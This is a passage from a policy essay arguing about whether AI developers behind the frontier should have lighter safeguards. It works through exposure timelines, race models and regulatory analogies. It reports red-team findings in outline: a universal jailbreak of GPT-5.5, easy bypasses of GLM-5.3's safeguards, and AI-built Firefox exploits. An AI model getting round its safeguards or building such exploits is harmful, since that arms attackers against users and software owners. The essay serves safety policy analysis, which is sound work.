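Short-term swings make any trend hard to see. The lag grows for a few months after a leader releases a much better model, then shrinks when a strong open-weight model comes out. On 1 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Mozilla found the best open-weight model five points behind on Epoch's index, down from an average of eight earlier in the year.

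Projecting a trend forward can mislead. Mozilla estimates that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months and then overtake them. Doubleword's title gave 3 December 2026 as the date for a frontier open-weight model, but by Raschka's measure the best open-weight model was still three months behind on that day.

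## What does a lag of a few months do to the case for weaker safeguards?

Both sides cite the short lag. The news site traeai quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called GLM-5.3 "another step towards the inevitable proliferation of very strong cyber capabilities". If every capability soon spreads to everyone, a leader's safeguards delay access by a few months at most, and a follower's seem to delay it even less. AISI describes the same few months as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to fix their systems before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

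Even when the lag runs out, a capability reaches misusers only if some developer releases a model that has it but lacks working safeguards. The first developer to do so ends the preparation time for everyone.

A rule that compares only capabilities can't identify this release. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 reports a score of 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets towards a working attack. Claude Fable 5 scored 78.0 percent, so GLM-5.3 was about 24 points behind the frontier. But the best of the other open-weight models on the card, Kimi K3, scored only 32.2 percent. Misusers who couldn't get past the closed models' safeguards therefore gained a model that scored 22 points higher than the ones they could already run.

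### A timeline with two followers

In a hypothetical example, a leader releases a model with a new hacking capability behind strong safeguards at month 0. Follower A has an equally capable model ready at month 5, and follower B at month 7. Defenders start work at month 0 and need until month 9 to fix the flaws that such models can exploit. If either follower releases its model without safeguards before month 9, defenders are exposed from that release until they finish.

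| Who releases without safeguards before month 9? | Exposure | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Months 5 to 9 | 4 months |
| Only A | Months 5 to 9 | 4 months |
| Only B | Months 7 to 9 | 2 months |
| Neither | None | 0 months |

A might say that its release makes no difference because B is about to do the same thing. But A's release adds the two months between month 5 and month 7. If B would have kept its safeguards, A adds all four months. A probably doesn't know what B will do. If q is the chance that B will release without safeguards, A's expected contribution in months is:

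2q + 4(1 − q) = 4 − 2q

Even if A is 80 percent sure that B will release without safeguards, A should expect its own release to add 2.4 months of exposure. Once A has released, B's release doesn't lengthen the exposure, but a second model can still add risk by attracting new misusers or helping misusers in other ways.

The two months that A adds are also worse than average, because defenders don't fix everything on the last day. Suppose the share of flaws still open falls steadily from 100 percent at month 0 to zero at month 9. It is 4/9 when A is ready and 2/9 when B is ready. Adding up the open share over time gives an exposure equivalent to this many months with every flaw open:

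- if A releases: ½ × 4 × 4/9 = 0.89
- if only B releases: ½ × 2 × 2/9 = 0.22

A's decision not to wait for B then accounts for three-quarters of the exposure, rather than half.

All of this assumes that defenders start preparing when the leader announces the capability. If they start only when attackers get a model, they still need nine months. A release by A would then expose them from month 5 to month 14, and a release by B from month 7 to month 16, so A's restraint would postpone the exposure without shortening it. The futility argument is therefore much stronger if defenders don't use the delay to prepare.

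It is also stronger when the frontier moves quickly. If the leader reaches a new dangerous capability every four months, and A releases each one without safeguards five months later, the periods of exposure run from month 5 to 9, 9 to 13, and so on. Defenders would never be fully protected, even if they could work on every capability at once.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the models that followed

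Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the closest real case. Fasano and colleagues say that Anthropic expected many other models to gain the ability to build exploits, and that it set up Project Glasswing, an access programme, to give trusted defenders a head start on attackers.

OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks, releasing GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4 percent of attempts at AISI's hardest set of hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. Under a rule based only on capability, OpenAI could have argued that GPT-5.5 added nothing new.

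GPT-5.5 had imperfect safeguards. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's expert testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that produced prohibited answers to every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. A skilled misuser might have found the same jailbreak. But OpenAI could at least update its safeguards in response, which Z.ai can't do for copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

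| Model | Release in 2026 | Who could use it | Hacking ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Selected defenders | First to build sophisticated exploits on its own | Restricted access |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | OpenAI's customers | Similar to Mythos Preview | Experts bypassed them, and OpenAI updated them |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | Anyone | Similar to a closed model from February | Allowed help with building exploits |
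| Kimi K3 | July | Anyone | Well below the leading models | Didn't prevent attempted attacks |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | Anyone | Close to Mythos Preview | Simple techniques usually bypassed them |

When misusers got a comparable model depends on the test. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 had completed it in two of ten. But Kimi K3 couldn't develop the most serious kind of exploit, and GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview at this. Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

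By that measure, defenders had four to five months after Anthropic's announcement before anyone could download a similar model. If OpenAI, the follower in this case, had published GPT-5.5's weights in April, defenders would have had only a few weeks. By keeping the model closed and guarded, OpenAI gave them about four more months.

### What did defenders do with the time?

By 22 May, roughly 50 Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 software flaws, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*. Baroi reports in *Anthropic Mythos Broke Firefox* that Mozilla fixed 271 of the flaws the model found in its Firefox browser in a version released on 22 April. Mozilla's engineers give the model only part of the credit, saying in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that they had also become much better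 at directing such models and filtering out false alarms.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies often have to test a fix first, in case it crashes their systems, and that many fixes require taking a system offline. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. The count of 10,000 flaws is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the world's software was when GLM-5.3 came out.

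The restriction also slowed some defenders. About 50 organisations had Mythos Preview, while most hospitals, small companies and volunteer programmers had to wait. Safeguards on other closed models also hindered defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because leading American models refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's models have found 2,436 flaws across 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and Z.ai classed more than 1,000 of them as critical or high in severity.

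An open release can therefore speed up defence as well as arm attackers. In the timeline, suppose that A's release at month 5 lets defenders finish at month 7 instead of month 9. The exposure would last two months, the same as if A had held back and only B had released without safeguards. A's release would improve on that outcome only if it sped up defence by more than two months.

But defenders can use a model without its weights being released to everyone. A developer can give hospitals and programmers access to a hosted model, or run the model for them. In August, for example, Z.ai invited maintainers of open-source projects to have a GLM model scan their code. Measures like these could give defenders most of the benefit sooner without giving attackers the same model on the same day. Defenders who can't send their code or data to an outside company would still need their own copy.

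### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai is a follower that held back, at least for the two weeks when it gave only vetted partners access to GLM-5.3. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying a release on safety grounds before. Concordia AI later wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, so Wagner isn't a detached observer, but the delay still sets a precedent.

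Two weeks is a small part of the time defenders need. If A in the timeline had waited two weeks, the exposure would have fallen from about four months to three and a half. Security partners could use the delay to fix some of the worst flaws GLM-5.3 had found, but most organisations would have little time to test and install the fixes. Tse and colleagues say that Z.ai published the weights once it had completed its safety evaluations and release preparations. Neither condition depended on whether defenders had finished their work.

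Z.ai's model card suggests that preparation time can also end without the release of a new model. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from further training, which raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4 percent in about two months. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another well-equipped team might have made some of the same gains. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its abilities on release day are only a lower limit on what people can eventually do with it.

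According to Donweb, Lambert observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, such as one from Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which sells a competing product. Brockman warned that models of this kind would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

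But a month without a known attack is weak evidence of safety. Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer, and they may take months to trace an attack. Attackers also seem to pay attention to open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that within nine days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak it. In August, before the weights of GLM-5.3 were public, researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

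### Firefox after the delay

Epoch AI's experiments measured more directly how little time defenders can have. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into attacks before users had the update. Anthropic had warned about such attacks in June, when its *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reported that Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and urged defenders to deploy fixes faster. Less than three months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3.

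*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) then tested whether the warning had been enough. GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each version came out. An attacker could read files on a person's computer if that person just visited a web page. The researchers gave the model up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers triggered no refusals or other safeguards from any company that hosted the model, including Z.ai.

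Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If Mozilla publishes a fix and ships it seven days later, an attacker who needs two days to build an attack can use it for five days, and one who needs 12 hours can use it for six and a half. The attacker gets another opportunity with each suitable fix, so this exposure continues, with no end point like month 9, until developers keep fixes private for longer or ship them faster than attackers can exploit them.

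The experiment also shows that defence is possible, because GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome even though Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 trying. They warn that a better open-weight model might succeed. They also spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including building a realistic test environment, so the price of about $1,000 per attack leaves out a lot of preparation. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a separate, previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

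### Safeguards that buy time

The idea that society should prepare for capabilities to spread is older than these models. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that controlling which AI systems people build and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They propose complementing these controls with adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion.

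In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what misusers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from malicious actors by tracking chips, protecting model weights and building in safeguards.

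Toner doesn't think restrictions can work indefinitely, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly after the first model reaches it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming laptop a couple of years later. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a similar point by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Even nuclear restrictions required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and they were enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable material that stays scarce as the technology improves.

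This is the best version of the futility argument, and Toner accepts it for the long run. But she still values the delay between a closed model and its open equivalent, and supports limited efforts to extend it. Forecasting dangerous capabilities also gives people more time to prepare. Companies can do this by testing how much their models help people with dangerous tasks.

If the purpose of safeguards is to buy time, the time a follower should hold back depends on both its lag and the time defenders need:

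holding period = time needed for defence − lag

With the nine months in the invented timeline, a follower would have to hold back for:

| Follower's lag | Holding period |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months |
| 5 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 2 months |
| 9 months or more | None |

Under this rule, a follower far enough behind would need only lighter safeguards because defenders would already be ready when its model arrived, not because a rival had released first. A follower that catches up faster would have to wait longer for defenders to be ready, so the lag has the opposite effect from the one it has in the futility argument.

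Defenders may take more or less than nine months, so a fixed date would be a poor condition for relaxing safeguards. Tse and colleagues suggest a better basis by including "societal resilience", society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, in their proposed risk thresholds. A model too dangerous to publish one year could then be acceptable the next if defences had improved. Tse and colleagues don't say how to measure resilience.

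For hacking, the Firefox experiment offers one possible test. Before a developer published a model's weights, independent researchers could use the model without safeguards to attack up-to-date versions of important software. If capable testers repeatedly failed, that would be evidence that defenders were ready, at least for the software tested. Researchers would also need to know how many hospitals, power companies and other critical users had installed the updates, because the fixes don't protect anyone still running an older version.

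Passing such a test would justify relaxing only the safeguards against misuse, and only for that level of capability. Toner says that adaptation buffers don't address the risk of AI systems escaping human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

Temporary safeguards could become permanent if some software owners never install fixes, and everyone who would benefit from the model would lose out. A developer might reasonably refuse to wait for the slowest company in the world. Someone would have to decide in advance which systems matter and how much protection is enough, and neither the developer nor its closed competitors would be neutral.

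### Would the same approach work for biology?

Toner lists several defences against engineered pathogens, while noting that she isn't an expert in biosecurity:

- screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other key materials
- vaccines and treatments that work against many pathogens, and the means to produce them quickly
- stockpiles of protective equipment
- better systems for detecting outbreaks

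Most of these defenses take longer to build than a software fix. Engineers can send a finished fix to millions of computers almost for free, whereas someone has to manufacture and deliver each dose of a vaccine. DNA screening might be quicker to introduce, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

Suppose the defences in the timeline take 36 months instead of nine, and the followers' dates stay the same.

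| | Hacking (9 months) | Biology (36 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure if A releases without safeguards | 4 months | 31 months |
| Exposure if only B does | 2 months | 29 months |
| Exposure if neither does until defences are ready | None | None |
| Share of the exposure that A prevents by holding back alone | 50% | About 6% |

A's restraint could still matter in biology, although A could use the last row to argue that it hardly does. The two months are the same length in both columns, and the harm in biology could be much greater. To take invented numbers, if each month of exposure carried a one in a thousand chance of an engineered epidemic that killed ten million people, A's two months would add 20,000 expected deaths.

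The table also shows that A and B together can prevent far more exposure in biology than in hacking, provided that both hold back until the defences are ready. That would be difficult to keep up for three years. Within that time, other developers would reach the capability, and if Toner is right about falling costs, a model with it might run on a gaming laptop.

Biology therefore needs protections that don't depend on every developer waiting, such as removing hazardous material from a model's training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which this made models much more resistant to later harmful training without reducing their performance on unrelated tasks. A developer behind the frontier could then publish a model that was useful for coding, translation and most research while keeping dangerous biological knowledge out of it.

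Toner thought the buffer for one biological capability had already begun when she wrote. OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. How soon followers will match the leaders is much less clear in biology than in hacking. A developer that relied on the hacking estimates to relax its biological safeguards would be guessing both how long its rivals would take to catch up and how long the defences would take to build.

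## Would weaker duties for followers lower safeguards across the industry?

When a developer relaxes its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones, its own model becomes part of the baseline, and the next developer can point to two weakly safeguarded models instead of one. Williams and colleagues warn that safety standards could erode in this way even if every company measured marginal risk perfectly. The erosion could be sudden, if one developer's weak safeguards lead many others to weaken theirs, or slow, if many decisions that each look harmless add up.

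### A sudden drop

If companies compare their models with the riskiest one available, the least responsible developer sets the standard for all of them. Its competitors see that they are paying for protections it doesn't have, and several may relax theirs at about the same time.

Each developer that weakens its safeguards gives the next one a better excuse to do the same, because the next one would add less harm. Suppose four developers have equally capable models, and 1,000 would-be misusers each have a 1 percent chance of success with a model that helps them. One developer has no working safeguards, and 600 of the misusers would use its model. Each further developer that drops its safeguards reaches half of the misusers who still lack a usable model. The second developer would therefore add two expected successes, the third one, and the fourth half of one.

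| Developers without working safeguards | Misusers with a usable model | Expected crimes | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 800 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 900 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 950 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The three developers that followed the lax developer add 3.5 crimes between them, an increase of 58 percent. The last to relax its safeguards adds only half a crime. But the three models are identical, and one looks less harmful than another only because of the order in which their developers relaxed safeguards.

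### Risk creep

Total risk can also rise when no developer is reckless. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses the term "risk creep" for a series of models that each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a lot.

Suppose each release raises total risk by 5 percent over the level just before it, and developers accept any increase of up to 10 percent. If the risk starts at R, it is R × 1.05ⁿ after n releases.

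| Releases | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the starting level | Within 10% of a moving baseline? | Within 10% of a fixed baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 5% | 10.25% | Yes | No |
| 5 | 5% | 28% | Yes | No |
| 10 | 5% | 63% | Yes | No |

No release ever breaks a limit measured from a moving baseline, even though ten releases raise total risk by 63 percent. If the baseline were fixed, the second release would break the limit.

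A developer can also stay under a limit on the risk each release adds by taking smaller steps, as noted in *marginal risk is bs*, a post from AI researcher David Krueger's newsletter. Twenty releases that each raise risk by 2.5 percent increase it by 64 percent in total, about as much as ten releases that each raise it by 5 percent. The post also notes that risk grows faster when there are more developers. If ten companies each raise risk by 1 percent a month, total risk rises by about 10 percent a month and more than triples in a year.

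These calculations assume that nothing reduces the risk between releases. If better defences cut it by 5 percent after each release, the total risk would barely change (1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975). The Frontier Model Forum objects that a standard set in 2023 and never adjusted would ignore changes in the threats people face. But a developer that considers only the 5 percent its own release adds has no reason to check whether defences have kept up.

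One remedy is to report a model's risk against both a pre-AI baseline and a current one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* makes the more modest recommendation that developers state clearly which baseline they are using. It also recommends that they disclose more about what drives the risk and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

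For the tenth release in the table, a developer reporting both figures would give 5 percent and 63 percent. The 5 percent helps people judge whether this developer's safeguards would make much difference now, while the 63 percent shows how far the whole industry has moved. Nobody can measure total risk this precisely, but developers could report trial results in the same way. The developer of Heron, the invented model from the first section, would report zero percentage points over the best competing model and 35 over people with no AI model.

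Reporting both figures wouldn't settle who has to act. The tenth release accounts for only about eight of the 63 points, so stopping it would leave total risk 55 percent above its starting level. Several developers, or a regulator with authority over all of them, would have to act to lower the total.

### What do models of technology races predict?

Formal models help explain how the leader responds when a follower gets close. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

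A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth just under s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e) × s. The two are equal when:

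s = Δ / e

If the leader chose a higher safety level than this, the second team would have a reason to overtake it. If the formula gives more than 1, the leader can be completely safe. With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 80 percent. If the follower narrows the lead to 0.1, even without winning, the leader cuts its safety to 20 percent, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 80 percent.

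More competitors usually raise the risk too. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and the stakes and uncertainty would lead two teams to choose 50 percent safety each, five teams under the same conditions would choose 20 percent each. But extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win.

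Armstrong and colleagues didn't include a regulator, but their assumptions can show how different rules would work. The table uses the close race, with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5.

| Minimum safety required | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | Leader | 80% |
| 70% for the leader only | 70% | Just under 60% | Follower | Just over 40% |
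| 70% for both | 80% | 70% | Leader | 20% |

In this model, a duty on the leader alone is safer than no duty, but it lets a less careful follower win the race. A duty on both is the safest option and also keeps the leader ahead. The follower's minimum could be up to ten points lower than the leader's without letting it overtake, because the capability gap is ten points. A developer far behind could therefore have much lighter duties without putting pressure on the leader, but a close follower could not.

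The model assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption in a model of two competing states. It also gives the weaker state some chance of winning, which shrinks as small leads in performance matter more. Races were usually more dangerous when small leads mattered more.

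Their result about the loser bears most directly on followers. Let g be the winner's share of influence over total safety, with the remaining 1 − g belonging to the loser. In the version where neither side knows its capability, both choose a safety level proportional to:

g + (1 − g) × (1 − e)

If only the winner matters, g and the whole expression both equal 1. If the winner and loser matter equally and enmity is 0.9, the expression falls to 0.55, so states that would have chosen 80 percent safety choose 44 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that each side then gets less of the benefit of its own caution and so invests less in it. AI followers have this kind of influence because people can misuse or be harmed by a follower's model regardless of who released first. Lighter duties could therefore make the follower's own model riskier and also give the leader less reason to be careful.

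A follower's own behaviour also depends on how far behind it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model rivalry between states and find that a laggard with little capability, or one on moderately good terms with the leader, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A more capable laggard facing a bitter rival will cut corners on safety for a chance to win, and may become safer once it has caught up. AI developers a few months behind look more like the more capable laggard, though commercial rivalry may be milder than the hostility between states in the model.

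Followers could get something other than lighter duties in return for accepting a slower pace. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analysed a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. A similar pact for AI could give followers access to research or safety tools instead of permission to use weaker safeguards.

A more recent model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), gives less reason to worry about followers. In one outcome, the follower always races at full speed, while the leader races to a chosen distance above a safety threshold, then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. The follower's speed does little harm in this outcome because danger depends on how far the most capable firm is ahead of safety research. But the paper is about the pace of development, and a follower well below the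 frontier can still cause harm by releasing a dangerous model without filters.

All these models assume that safety reduces speed or performance. That fits long evaluations and pauses better than misuse filters, which a company can add without slowing the training of its next model. They also tend to have a single prize for winning the race, whereas AI companies release new products every few months and can lose customers over a scandal. The models are useful for finding ways a rule could backfire, but their percentages aren't forecasts.

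### Medical devices and railways

American regulators have long judged some new products by comparing them with old ones. Many medical devices reach the market under section 510(k) of the country's food and drug law. The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate, instead of proving from scratch that the device is safe and effective. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety.

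A device cleared this way can become the predicate for the next one, so a chain of comparisons can run for decades. The chain may start with a device that was sold before the system began in 1976 and that the FDA had never assessed. A device can remain eligible as a predicate even after its maker voluntarily recalls it.

The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, reviewed the system at the FDA's request. It concluded in 2011 that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't establish that a device is safe and effective, because clearance mainly shows that the device is similar to a predicate. It did not claim that the devices already in use were unsafe, but it recommended a new system covering devices before and after they went on sale.

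The ASR XL, a metal hip implant made by DePuy, reached American patients through this route without a clinical trial. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its ancestry in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013 and found 95 devices going back more than five decades. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. In British records, roughly one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

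The FDA kept the 510(k) process. Defenders of the process say that it brings small improvements to patients without a full trial each time, and that the FDA can still demand laboratory or clinical data. The law professor Ralph Hall found that fewer than 0.5 percent of the 510(k) submissions he studied led to a recall of the most serious class between 2005 and 2009. That is a narrow measure of safety, but it suggests that comparison with existing products works reasonably well for most devices.

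A moving baseline for AI resembles the chain of predicates, because each new model can rely on the one before it. But the 510(k) rule requires a new device to be as safe as its predicate. A follower that matched the leader's capability with weaker safeguards would fail that test unless it could choose a laxer rival's model as the predicate instead of the leader's.

The European rail principle described earlier, that a new system must be "globally at least as good" as existing ones, removes that choice. New systems are compared with the state of the art, so the requirement rises as railways get safer. Under a similar rule for AI, a follower would have to match the best safeguards in use on models of similar capability. This would prevent both sudden and gradual declines in the quality of safeguards. Total risk could still grow as more models came into use, just as more trains can mean more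 accidents even if each train is as safe as the last.

### "Everyone else is doing it"

Some critics think the comparison with rivals is wrong regardless of its effect on the industry. Krueger imagines a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. It then learns that another laboratory is just as careless. Nobody would think this made the first laboratory's carelessness acceptable.

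The laboratory example is most effective against a developer that misapplies the idea of marginal risk. The careless laboratory nearly doubles the chance of a pandemic, so it would be unacceptable even if judged by its honestly calculated marginal risk. The same reasoning applies to AI accidents and loss of control. It is harder to apply to criminal misuse, because a follower may correctly say that most of the crimes would have happened without its model.

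Krueger has two further objections that also apply to misuse. The first is that "everyone else is doing it" doesn't excuse putting everyone's lives at risk, though it is sometimes a fair excuse. The second is that this excuse undermines cooperation, when developers should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks. In the example with four developers, the last one to relax its safeguards adds half a crime, but if the three that came after the lax one agreed to keep theirs, they would prevent 3.5 crimes.

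In the comments on the post, one reader objected that people defend working at Anthropic because they believe their work improves the odds of a good future, not because it adds little risk. Krueger replied that he was criticizing institutions for using "marginal risk" to justify unacceptable risks, not any individual's reasons for working there.

Another disagreement was about arithmetic. Krueger had estimated that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk would be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter answered with an example in which each developer has an 80 percent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90 percent chance of being misaligned:

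- with two developers, the chance of catastrophe is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4 percent
- with three developers, it is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28 percent

The third developer adds 2.88 points, far less than a third of the total. Krueger accepted that the estimate was too simple but said it was more accurate when the risks were smaller. If three developers each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be 2.97 percent and the third developer would add 0.98 points, about a third of the total.

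The commenter's figures also give good reason not to be reassured by a small marginal risk, since the third developer adds little risk only because catastrophe is already so likely. The commenter called the scenario "clearly terrible" and agreed that the calculation ignores possible coordination.

### Could conditions stop the slide?

OpenAI's policy allows it to relax safeguards in response to a rival only if it stays more protective than that rival and announces the change. The first condition stops companies that follow it from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it still lets them all weaken their safeguards almost to the level of a company that ignores it. Suppose companies A and B both follow it, and their safeguards stop 90 and 80 percent of misuse attempts. A may drop to 81 percent, but B can't respond by dropping further, because A is still more protective. Without the condition,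 A could fall to 75 percent, B to 70, and so on.

If a company publicly announced that it was weakening its safeguards, customers, journalists and governments could object. Williams and colleagues suggest that visible retreats could damage trust in the whole industry, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. But competitors, who may have struggled to confirm how well the company protects its model, would also learn from the announcement that its safeguards are weaker than before.

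The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards as strict as the current baseline across the industry and share enough information for others to check. This commitment resembles the rail principle if "baseline" means the best current practice, but if it means the weakest safeguards on any comparable model, the commitment permits the sudden drop it should prevent.

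Companies at the frontier also argue that strict duties on one developer let the least careful developers take the lead. Anthropic gave this reason when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the largest developers, says that a fixed standard could handicap a company whose rivals use weaker safeguards, and may be unsustainable without industry-wide or international rules. The race in which only the leader must meet a minimum shows how a less careful developer could take the lead.

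But this argument supports easing the leader's duties somewhat or holding every developer to the same standard. It doesn't support weaker duties for followers, which would increase the leader's disadvantage and help less careful developers catch up.

### The evidence so far

There is little sign yet of a general collapse in safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several also added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In November 2026, three months after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download, Anthropic delayed a model because its misuse filters weren't good enough.

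Companies' safety policies have nevertheless come to depend more on what rivals do since 2023, as the changes to Anthropic's and OpenAI's competitor clauses show. Bengio and colleagues add that most companies' risk management is still voluntary, so companies could reverse the improvements of 2025 as easily as they made them.

None of this shows what companies would have done without competitor clauses. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a more controlled test. People played a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. They chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their general attitude to risk alone didn't explain these choices. The players had no customers, regulators or reputations to protect, so companies may behave better. But both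 tendencies are what one would expect if lax followers tempt others to copy them.

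## What do AI laws and liability rules ask of developers behind the frontier?

A company can abandon a voluntary policy when a rival undercuts it, but it still has to follow the law. Most existing AI laws select developers by computing power and revenue, regardless of what other models can do. Other models matter mainly in the EU's definition of its most strictly regulated class of models and in liability cases, where a court has to consider whether the victim would have suffered the same harm anyway.

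| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Do other models matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, or with capabilities like those of the most advanced models | Yes, in deciding whether a model belongs to the class |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Companies that sign it | Yes, for security and outside evaluation |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers using more than 10²⁶ calculations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | No |
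| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same developers as in California | No |
| Negligence law | In force, barely tested on AI | Anyone whose carelessness causes harm | Possibly, as a defence |

### The EU's moving definition

The strictest duties for AI models under the EU's AI Act apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A company that puts such a model on the EU market must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

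A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Whether a follower's model qualifies therefore depends on how its capabilities compare with those of the leading models, regardless of how weak a rival's safeguards are.

Comparing every new model with the frontier would be slow, so legislators had the Commission presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI's estimates show how this presumption and the higher American threshold would classify four well-known models by computing power alone.

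| Model | Calculations used in training | Score on Epoch's index | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 | No | No |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
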